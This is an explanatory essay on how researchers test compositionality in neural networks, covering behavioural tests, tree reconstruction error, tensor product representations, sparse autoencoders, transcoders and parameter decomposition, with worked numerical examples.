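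To test for overgeneralisation, they put exceptions in the training data. Under the rules, `reverse echo A B C` gives C C B A, because `echo` doubles the last symbol, but in the altered examples the answer was A B C C. At one point in training, the transformer gave the regular answer to 88% of the exceptions, which suggests that it had learned the rule. Hardly any overgeneralisation occurred when exceptions were more common. Here too the result depends on the grammar. If `reverse echo` were an idiom with its own entry, like "high seas", then A B C C would be its ordinary meaning, not an exception to the rule.

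### Localism, one bracket at a time

Composition is local if the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, however those parts were built. Arithmetic is local in this sense: we can replace (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) without changing the result. Hupkes and colleagues test for this by making the network work through an expression from the inside out. Take the input `echo append C , prepend B , A`:

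1. The innermost part is `prepend B , A`, which puts its second argument first. Given this part alone, the network should answer A B.
2. The tester puts that answer back into the expression and asks for the value of `append C , A B`. The network should answer C A B.
3. The tester asks for the value of `echo C A B`, and the network should answer C A B B.

The tester then gives the network the whole original input at once and checks whether the output matches the final answer from the step-by-step procedure. The test scores only this agreement, so wrongly answering B A in the first step doesn't lower the network's score if the two final outputs match.

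This procedure is possible because the meaning of a PCFG SET expression is a sequence of symbols that is itself an expression of the language, so the tester can put the network's answer straight back into the input. English lacks this property, since the meaning of a phrase is not another piece of English.

The outputs agreed in only about half the cases. The convolutional network did best, as one might expect from a design that uses local operations. Hupkes and colleagues examined 300 examples with mistakes and found that the most common mistakes involved sequences of more than five symbols, which were longer than any argument in the training data. A network might answer `reverse echo A B C D E` correctly but fail on `reverse A B C D E E`, although both have the same answer. In a separate check, the recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero for arguments of more than five symbols, while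 the other two networks handled slightly longer ones.

Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the networks learned combinations such as `reverse echo` and applied each in a single step. If so, the step-by-step procedure uses the wrong syntax for the network. When `reverse echo` is a single part, `echo A B C D E` is not a constituent of the input, so the tester has no reason to replace it with its value.

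A simpler possibility is that the networks failed because the procedure gave them unfamiliar inputs. Hupkes and colleagues reply that the required outputs were not longer than usual, so a network with a general `reverse` operation should have succeeded. This is a good reason to doubt that the networks had such an operation, but it also means that a low localism score may reflect a poorly learned function rather than a global way of composing.

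### Tree reconstruction error

A test of internal representations avoids some of these difficulties, but the tester still has to supply a grammar. The best-known measure is tree reconstruction error, which Andreas (2019) introduced in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. The tester supplies three things:

- a derivation for each input, which is a tree that shows how the input is built from basic parts, such as ⟨green, square⟩ for a picture of a green square
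- a composition function, such as addition, that combines the vectors of two parts
- a measure of the distance between vectors.

A computer then searches for a vector for each basic part, so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the network's own representations. The tree reconstruction error is the average distance that remains:

TRE = min (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ)).

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's representation of input i, f̂(dᵢ) is the vector built by following that input's derivation, δ is the distance and n is the number of inputs. The minimum is over all choices of vectors for the basic parts. An error of zero means the representations satisfy the equation for a structure-preserving map exactly, and a small error means they nearly do.

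To see how much depends on the composition function, suppose a network represents each of four pictures by a single number:

| | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 10 |
| green | 6 | 30 |

If the tester chooses multiplication, setting blue = 2, green = 6, square = 1 and triangle = 5 makes the error zero. If the tester chooses addition, no values for the parts can bring the average error below 4. For example, blue = 0, green = 4, square = 2 and triangle = 10 give the right number for three pictures, but 14 instead of 30 for the green triangle. So the same representations are perfectly compositional under multiplication but not under addition.

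Andreas shows that the measure becomes useless if the computer also searches for the best composition function without restrictions. As long as every input has its own derivation, we can define the composition function as a list that pairs the representations of the parts with whatever representation the network gives the whole. The error is then zero for any network. The representations must also pass the substitution test, but they nearly always do, because learned vectors are rarely identical. This is the same emptiness problem that arises in the theory of language. Andreas concludes that committing to a restricted composition function in advance is "essentially inevitable" for the tester.

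Andreas used addition as the composition function and measured the error for vectors that represented two-word English phrases. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. Phrases that people rated as more compositional also tended to have lower errors (a correlation of −0.34). These results give modest support for choosing addition, but that support relies on human judgments from outside the measure.

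A useless code can also have a low error. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, in which a "speaker" described two objects in an invented code and a "listener" had to identify them. Pairs whose codes had lower errors tended to perform more similarly on familiar and unfamiliar objects. But they also tended to perform worse overall, largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. Such a code is trivially compositional, since the meaning of the whole never changes when a part does.

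The tester also has to justify the derivations. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), which tests phrases in language models, takes its derivations from annotated grammatical trees. The method needs exactly two parts at each step, so a standard conversion splits larger groups by convention. For example, if the annotation treats "the old dog" as a group of three words, the conversion divides it into "the" and "old dog", whether or not a language model does anything similar.

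Some representations are easier to decompose than others, whatever the parts are. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for this by comparing the error for real visual attributes with the error for randomly assigned ones. If the error is no lower for the real attributes, then a low error is not evidence for the tester's choice of parts.

### Must the constituents be present?

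An older dispute about what it takes for a representation to have parts underlies these measurements. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain the systematicity of thought, such as the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that thoughts are built from symbols, so that whenever someone has either thought, it contains symbols for John, Mary and loving. A network might have one unit for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated unit for "Mary loves John", and then nothing in its design would guarantee that it could represent both. They said that a network whose designers gave it symbols as constituents would merely implement a traditional symbol system.

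Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed the tensor product representation, which stores a symbolic structure in a single array of numbers. It treats each constituent as a filler in a role. In the sequence 5, 2, the filler 5 has the role "first" and the filler 2 has the role "second". Every filler and every role has its own vector. For each filler and its role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. We then add the tables together.

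Let 5 be (1, 2), let 2 be (3, 1), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). Then:

```
5 in first place     2 in second place     the sequence 5, 2
    1   1                3  -3                 4  -2
    2   2         +      1  -1          =      3   1
```

The sequence 2, 5 gives a different table, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the representation preserves order. If both digits had the same role, the two sequences would give the same table. Researchers call that scheme a bag of words because it records which items occur but not where.

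We can recover both digits exactly from the final table, although neither occupies a particular place in it. Averaging the two numbers in each row gives (1, 2), the vector for 5. Taking half the difference between them gives (3, 1), the vector for 2.

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. A representation has concatenative compositionality if the complex expression contains its constituents, as a written sentence contains its words. It has functional compositionality if general and reliable procedures can build the expression from its constituents and recover them from it. The table above meets only the functional standard. Van Gelder thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked this possibility. In the same year, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that constituents that are not actually present cannot cause anything and so cannot explain how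 a system behaves.

However, whether a constituent is "actually present" can depend on how we describe the numbers. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same sequence gives a table with the vector for 5 in the first column and the vector for 2 in the second, so each constituent now has its own place. A simple invertible calculation turns either table into the other, which means they contain the same information in different coordinates.

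### Fitting roles to trained networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether ordinary recurrent networks build such representations without being designed to. In each network, an encoder turned a sequence of up to six digits into a vector, and a decoder produced an output sequence from that vector. They chose a set of roles, then fitted vectors for the digits and roles so that the sum of their tensor products came as close as possible to the encoder's vector. The fit included a free linear transformation, so it could not distinguish between the two tables described above.

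They judged each fit by substituting it for the encoder and leaving the decoder unchanged. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences for which the decoder still gives the right output. They tried six role schemes. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, the role of the digit 2 could be its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its neighbours (5 and 4), its position in a tree, or a single role shared by all the digits.

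| Network and task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right network, copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Left-to-right network, reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Left-to-right network, interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Left-to-right network, sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
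| Tree-based network, copying | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Two-directional network, copying | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

(Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the sequence.)

The scheme that uses both positions did best for every left-to-right network, but it contains all the information in either one-directional scheme, so in principle it can't fit worse than they do. The large gaps between schemes are more informative. Positions from the left worked much better than positions from the right for copying, and much worse for reversing. For sorting, where the original order doesn't matter, a bag of words did almost as well as any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues infer that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them.

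The network that read and wrote in both directions fitted none of the schemes. It was also the least accurate at copying, at 83%, so it may never have learned a reliable way to represent order. But as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, it may equally have used roles they didn't try.

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task that turns commands into actions. For example, `jump opposite left` means turn left twice and then jump. The network got 98% of the test commands right. Among the hand-designed schemes, the one based on neighbours had the highest substitution accuracy, at 44%, and none of the others reached 11%. A tester who tried only these schemes could have concluded that the network had no compositional representation.

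Soulos and colleagues then trained a second network to choose a role for each word from 50 unlabelled roles. Substitution accuracy rose to 95%. They worked out what many of the roles were for by studying the network's choices. One role occurred only with the word `and`, and another marked the last word before `after`. They then wrote rules for assigning the roles, based only on the training commands, and these rules matched the second network's choices exactly for 98.7% of the test commands.

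They also edited the representations. From the encoder's vector for `jump opposite left`, they subtracted the contribution of `opposite` in its role and added that of `around`. The decoder then produced the actions for `jump around left`. Several such replacements in a row usually had the expected effect too. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin. We can write any vector as a sum in endlessly many ways, so finding one such description of a representation means little. But this description correctly predicted what the decoder would do after a change, which is a reason to treat its terms as real constituents.

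The tester supplied less than before, but Soulos and colleagues still assumed that each word was a filler and that the whole was a sum of filler-role products.

The results were much weaker for networks trained on natural sentences. McCoy and colleagues examined four sentence encoders and found that a bag of words approximated them nearly as well as structured roles did on most tasks. An exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the approximation with tree roles matched one tree-based encoder's original predictions 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a bag of words. Tests with carefully matched sentences also showed some sensitivity to structure. Soulos and colleagues applied their learned roles to the same four encoders and found no evidence of compositional structure. This negative result applies only to sums of fillers in roles, and a different form of composition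 might still fit these encoders.

### Separate weights for separate subroutines

A network might represent its inputs compositionally without having separate machinery for each part of a task. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested whether networks do have such machinery, a stronger property that they call structural compositionality. They argue that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A system with explicit, separate representations of colour and shape might still call a blue circle red if it had learned that blue things are very rare, and so fail a behavioural test for the structure it has.

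In one of their tasks, the network sees four images and has to pick the odd one out. Three show one shape inside another and touching it. The fourth breaks the rule, either because neither shape is inside the other or because the shapes don't touch. The network might learn separate subroutines for "inside" and "touching", or a single template for the combination.

Lepori and colleagues trained a network on the full task, froze its weights, and searched for a small subset of them that could detect "inside" with all the other weights set to zero. If the network has a separate subroutine for "inside", this subnetwork should do well when the odd image violates "inside" and badly when it violates "touching". Deleting the subnetwork should leave the rest of the network able to detect "touching" but not "inside". If the network has only a template, performance should suffer equally on both kinds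 of case.

They ran such tests on image networks and on a small language model that had to judge grammatical agreement, as in "the house near the fields is on fire". The results mostly favored separate subroutines, but unevenly. In a task that combined number with contact, "touching" seemed to have its own small subnetwork, while number was spread more widely through the weights. Pretraining made the language model's subnetworks more consistently separate but did not help the image networks.

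Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so the search might find a subnetwork that the original network never used. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Some of their results, including the weak one for number and contact, were not significantly different from those for the random networks. The evidence for separate subroutines comes from the results that did differ significantly.

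The method requires the tester to name the subroutines in advance, but more than one set of subroutines may solve the task. "Inside and touching" is true in exactly the same cases as "inside, and not inside without touching". A network could therefore solve the task with one detector for "inside" and another that returns false only when the shapes are inside without touching. The second detector differs from a plain "touching" detector only when the shapes are neither inside nor touching. Lepori and colleagues include such images when they search for the subnetwork, but not in the two sets of cases on which they score it, so the two detectors would give identical results on those sets.

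By the standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), all five of Hupkes and colleagues' tests provide evidence about behaviour, not mechanism. The role-fitting experiments examine an intermediate state, but only the vector passed from the encoder to the decoder. Soulos and colleagues say it is still unknown how the encoder's weights turn a command into that vector.

Hupkes and colleagues could write down the syntax of their inputs because they had designed the task. But Gauderis and colleagues (2026) use "syntax" to mean a division of the network itself into connected parts, which no designer has chosen in advance.

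## Which decomposition should count as a network's syntax?

The architecture is the obvious candidate, because a transformer is already divided into layers, heads and neurons whose connections are known. But layer boundaries don't have to match the steps of the computation, and two networks with the same number of layers can compute the same function through different intermediate quantities.

### One price list, three networks

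Suppose a boat trip costs 5 euros for an adult and 4 for a child, and a network has to turn the number of adults a and the number of children c into the total price. A single layer with the weights 5 and 4 is enough. So is either of these two-layer networks, whose units only multiply by weights and add:

| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | 3 adults and 1 child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
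| A | 2a + c (drinks) | a + c (people) | drinks + 3 × people | 7 + 12 = 19 |
| B | a (adults) | a + c (people) | adults + 4 × people | 3 + 16 = 19 |

Network A fits a tour operator who charges 3 euros per person plus 1 euro per drink, and serves each adult two drinks and each child one. Network B fits an operator who charges 4 euros per person plus 1 euro more per adult. For any given group, all three networks give the same price.

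In matrix form, W1 holds the weights into the hidden units and W2 the weights out of them. To turn A into B, we choose an invertible matrix R and insert it between the layers together with its inverse, so that the two cancel:

W2 W1 = (W2 R)(R⁻¹ W1).

```
W1 = [2 1]     W2 = [1 3]     R = [1 1]     R⁻¹ = [1 -1]
     [1 1]                        [0 1]           [0  1]

R⁻¹ W1 = [1 0]     W2 R = [1 4]
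         [1 1]
```

Both products equal [5 4]. Any invertible R works, so infinitely many pairs of hidden quantities produce this price list. Multiplying the two matrices merges the layers into one and removes the hidden units.

An investigator who has only network A faces the same choice. Its hidden state is the pair (drinks, people), but subtracting people from drinks gives the number of adults, so we can also recover both activations exactly from (adults, people). Even requiring mechanistic faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out either description. The fact that A's units are drinks and people doesn't settle the choice either, because a purely linear network does nothing to one unit separately, and its computation is the same whichever quantities are the units.

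### What a nonlinearity settles

The two networks no longer compute the same function if each hidden unit replaces a negative sum with zero, as many real neurons do. For example, the inputs could be a = 2 and c = −3, which are valid numbers even though there can't be −3 passengers. In network A, the hidden sums are 1 and −1, which become 1 and 0, and the output is 1. In network B, they are 2 and −1, which become 2 and 0, and the output is 2.

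For the swap to be safe for every hidden state, changing coordinates and then setting negative values to zero must give the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. The only changes that meet this condition are reordering the units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, and combinations of these. The nonlinearity therefore determines the neurons, except for their order and scale.

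But it does not fully settle the question. For real passengers, no hidden sum is negative, so A and B still agree on every example an investigator is likely to collect. Layers can also still be added without changing the result. Any number x equals the positive part of x minus the positive part of −x, so two extra neurons can carry a value through an additional layer unchanged.

Transformers also contain sequences of linear operations. An attention head multiplies its input vectors by one matrix, takes a weighted average, and multiplies the result by another matrix. No nonlinearity acts between the two matrices, so we can insert R and its inverse there without changing the head's output. The same is mostly true of the residual stream, which components read from and write to through linear maps, although a normalisation step restricts the choice of R.

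### Neurons, heads and superposition

If we take neurons and attention heads as the parts, they recombine through the network's own wiring without error, but they're hard to describe. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers seem too coarse.

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. For example, three features can be represented by three arrows of length 1 in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. To test for a feature, we project the activation onto its arrow and set negative results to zero. If only one feature is active, its test gives 1 and the other two give 0, so we can tell three features apart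 using two dimensions. If two are active together, each of their tests gives only 0.5, and the method becomes less accurate.

On this hypothesis the useful parts are directions in activation space, and there are more of them than neurons. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can't find them, because they never return more directions than there are dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

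A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations at one place in the original network. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, f is the long list, and b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. The function σ sets negative values to zero or keeps only the k largest values. Each entry in f is the activation of one feature (many papers say "latent"), and each feature has its own direction in W_dec. The features are the parts, and they recombine by addition. To get x̂, each active feature's direction is multiplied by its activation, and the results are added together with b_dec. The error is x minus x̂.

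Researchers measure the error's effect by substituting x̂ for x in the running network. Sharkey and colleagues report that substituting reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. In GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the autoencoders were trained on task-specific data and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

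Some researchers add an "error node" that holds whatever the features missed. The features and the error node then sum exactly to the original activation, but the node has no description. A linear function of the original activation predicts much of the error, so the error isn't just noise. A larger dictionary of features reduces the error, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that in the limit there would be one feature for each data point. An autoencoder like that would be as uninformative as Zadrozny's lookup tables for idioms, because both give each case its own entry.

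Sparse autoencoders also supply only half of a syntax, because they decompose the network's activations at one point but not the weights that turn those activations into the next ones.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a neuron block's output from the block's input. Each feature stands for a small step of computation that detects a pattern in the input and adds a fixed direction to the output. The steps combine by addition, and the transcoder can replace the block. The error is the difference between its output and the block's.

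If a computation is spread over several layers, using a separate transcoder for each layer will split it into pieces. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting one feature write to several later layers, with a different direction for each. A related design, the crosscoder, can reconstruct the activations of many layers at once.

With such features, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a particular input. Its nodes are the features that were active, and its edges estimate how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. The graph shows how parts connect, as a compositional explanation must, but these parts belong to the transcoders rather than the original network. Transcoders compute in a different form from the blocks they imitate, which makes their account hard to relate to the network's weights, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting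 Language Model Parameters*. The graph doesn't show which weights to edit to change a behaviour. It is also hard to predict from the transcoders what the network will do on data unlike their training data.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves and writes them as a sum of simpler pieces. In the methods that have reached language models, each piece is a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix reads one combination of its inputs and writes it to the outputs in fixed proportions. The first layer of network A has many exact splits of this kind, including these two:

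```
by hidden unit:   [2 1]  =  [2 1]  +  [0 0]
                  [1 1]     [0 0]     [1 1]

by passenger:     [2 1]  =  [2 0]  +  [0 1]
                  [1 1]     [1 0]     [0 1]
```

In the split by hidden unit, one piece counts drinks and the other counts people. In the split by passenger, one piece handles adults, each of whom adds two drinks and one person, and the other handles children. Both splits have the same sum, so we need another way to choose between them. For a group of only children, the split by passenger needs just one piece, because we can delete the adult piece without changing the result. The split by hidden unit always needs both. Parameter decomposition searches for splits in which each input needs as few pieces as possible, so it would select the split by passenger, provided that the data include some groups without adults or without children. If every group were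 mixed, both splits would always need two pieces, and this criterion wouldn't favor either.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition and tested it on three toy models. This method estimates how much each component matters for a given input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, deletes random amounts of the components that seem unnecessary and checks whether the output stays the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used the successor method to recover a known two-step circuit in a toy transformer, and found components of GPT-2 small that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball.

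Random deletion can miss harmful combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues train against an adversary that searches for the most damaging deletions. They also require that deleting any combination of the unnecessary pieces preserve the output, not just deleting all of them at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it, so both count as necessary.

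They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 internal matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 pieces were needed at each token position. Whatever the pieces fail to cover goes into a leftover matrix for each layer matrix, so that the total always equals the original weights. The table shows how well the model predicts text without the leftovers. (Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of its original training at which the model had reached the same loss.)

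| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 3.02 | 8% |

The leftovers cause little of the damage. Most of it comes from switching off pieces that were supposed to be unnecessary, which a short explanation must be able to ignore. The adversary causes even more damage. The gap between the original model's predictions and the decomposed model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, but these results fall far short of their strict requirement.

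The method still beats transcoders by their measurements. They replaced all four neuron blocks at once with ordinary or cross-layer transcoders, which damaged the model's predictions more than their method did at the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. They concede that this comparison is arguably unfair, because researchers usually train transcoders to match each layer's activations, whereas they trained their own pieces on the final output. They make a narrower claim against transcoders trained on the final output, which is that their pieces are more robust when evaluation conditions differ from training conditions.

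The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers typically spanned several heads, as we'd expect if heads were the wrong parts. But the penalties that produced these pieces are choices too, and the researchers say they aren't confident that their penalty for complexity is the best one. They also note that one must first accept that mechanisms "can be said to exist in non-toy networks".

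### How far to depart from the original wiring

Gauderis and colleagues arrange interpretability methods by how closely the new parts have to follow the old ones:

| Level | Example | What has to match the original | What the method can't capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output | Nothing, since the method proposes no parts | Any difference between networks that compute the same function in different ways |
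| 1. Architectural | Attention heads | Everything, since the parts are the original ones | Units that cross the architecture's boundaries or lie inside a single component |
| 2. Piecewise | Transcoders | Each component separately | Patterns that span or combine components |
| 3. Global | Attribution graphs | The output of the whole network | Which original component did what, unless a further assumption links them |
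| 4. Intrinsic | Transformers trained to have mostly zero weights | Nothing, since the method analyses a new model | How any existing network works |

From level 1 to level 4, methods can search for a wider range of parts, but those parts become harder to trace back to the original network. For example, a computation might start in layer 3 and finish in layer 7. A level 2 method can't represent it as one part, because it has to match each layer separately. A level 3 method can, because it only has to match the final output. But then a part of the explanation needn't correspond to anything in layer 3 or layer 7, so we need an extra premise to say where in the network the computation happens. Gauderis and colleagues mention the linearity of the residual stream as one such premise, since it lets us treat each layer's contribution as a separate term in a sum.

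The comparison doesn't include parameter decomposition, which doesn't fit neatly into any row. When every piece and leftover is included, each matrix matches the original exactly, as level 2 requires. When most of the pieces are off, only the final output has to match, as at level 3. The pieces can cross the boundaries between heads and still be located in the weights. This is an advantage over attribution graphs, but so far the evidence for it in a whole language model comes from one small model.

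No level is correct in itself. Someone who wants to edit a particular matrix needs the trace, while someone who wants to know what algorithm a network follows may not need it. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing among candidate decompositions by description length, but this assumes that there are several worth considering.

### Are autoencoder features canonical?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's "true features", leaving only one choice of syntax. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

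One test of completeness moves features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. The test used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. A further comparison used two existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model. If adding a feature improves the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, the feature carries information that the smaller one lacked. If it makes them worse, the smaller one already had that information and now includes it twice.

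Some features from the larger dictionary helped and others did harm, and cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted well which would do which. In the smallest GPT-2 autoencoders, features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to help, and the rest tended to do harm. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the 768-feature autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's average error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger one's rose from 2.2 to 2.5. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart, so the small dictionaries were incomplete.

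Larger dictionaries regroup existing features as well as adding missing ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent every coloured shape with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so a large dictionary tends to have a feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square", even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately. The networks in Hupkes and colleagues' tests may have done something similar when they treated a pair of functions as a single unit.

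To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second sparse autoencoder to build each of the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 autoencoder from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, and words that start with a capital E, among others. The meta-features closely resembled the features of a small autoencoder trained directly on the network, which supports the idea that large dictionaries recombine the contents of small ones.

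The breakdown is far from complete, since the meta-features accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model correctly picked the feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results are good evidence that many features aren't atomic, but the meta-features may not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

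Parameter decomposition partly addresses the splitting problem. Suppose a network has one mechanism for cats, and a decomposition copies it into a piece for Siamese cats and a piece for Persian cats. A transcoder's encoder can switch the Persian feature off when the cat is Siamese, but a piece of a weight matrix has no such switch. If both copies respond to cats in general, a Siamese cat activates both, so deleting the Persian piece changes the output and the decomposition fails its own test. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders, as this reasoning predicts, but that doesn't show that their pieces are unique.

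### Do the same features return?

A simpler test of uniqueness is to train a second autoencoder of the same size on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 for the language model Llama 3 8B and found that the two autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

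Part of the difference from 30% may come from how shared features are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in using a stricter criterion. It pairs features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counts a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one-to-one pairing alone barely changed their results, but they compared only decoder directions.

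The kind of autoencoder matters more. In this selection from their results, "active features" is the typical number for each token, and "variance explained" measures how good the reconstruction is:

| How the autoencoder limits activity | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the k largest | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
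| Keeps the k largest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Keeps the k largest | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

An investigator can therefore get more stable features by accepting worse reconstructions. More training also helps, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten times as much data.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper decline in the small model Pythia-70m. With three seeds, 64% of the features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. At 256, most features almost never fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

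Lim and colleagues also showed that a single training run can be used to predict which features are stable. Six statistics from that run, such as how often and how strongly a feature fires, ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to others in the same dictionary. Features with close neighbors were more likely to reappear in other runs than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

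Gerasimov and colleagues propose an explanation of instability that again involves the matrix R. Suppose several features lie in one plane. Many pairs of directions span that plane, so different training runs may find different pairs even though they recover the same plane. To test this, they built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

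The unstable features of GPT-2 behave similarly. The space they span in one run fits the unstable features of other runs well. This suggests a more modest syntax, in which some parts are whole subspaces with no preferred axes. However, this space has far more dimensions than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill about 60% of the available dimensions, and the stable ones 80%. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

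Unstable features also matter less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the network's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. So the runs differ mostly in details, such as fragments of words and punctuation. But a feature that returns in every run may still be a compound like "blue square", because the same training objective favors forming it each time. Stability across seeds is evidence that a feature is not an accident of one run, but it does not affect Leask and colleagues' findings about dictionary size.

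Stability is better than a convincing description at ruling out features that don't reflect anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of the features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well at predicting when they would fire.

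## What do the parts mean, and can any meaning be made to fit?

An investigator who has settled on a network's parts still has to say what each part means, and "meaning" can refer to three different things. Take a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has three hidden units, and its output is the weighted sum of their values:

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
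| P | a + b | 1 |
| Q | a + b | 0 |
| R | c | 1 |

P and Q compute the same function, and most people would describe both as "the sum of the first two numbers". But their causal roles differ. Changing P changes the output, while changing Q never does, because Q's outgoing weight is zero. Two units can also have the same causal role but compute different functions. If we replaced P with a unit whose value is 2a + 2b and whose outgoing weight is 1/2, the new unit would contribute exactly what P did.

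A human description can conflict with both. Someone who had only seen inputs where b was zero might describe P as "a copy of a".

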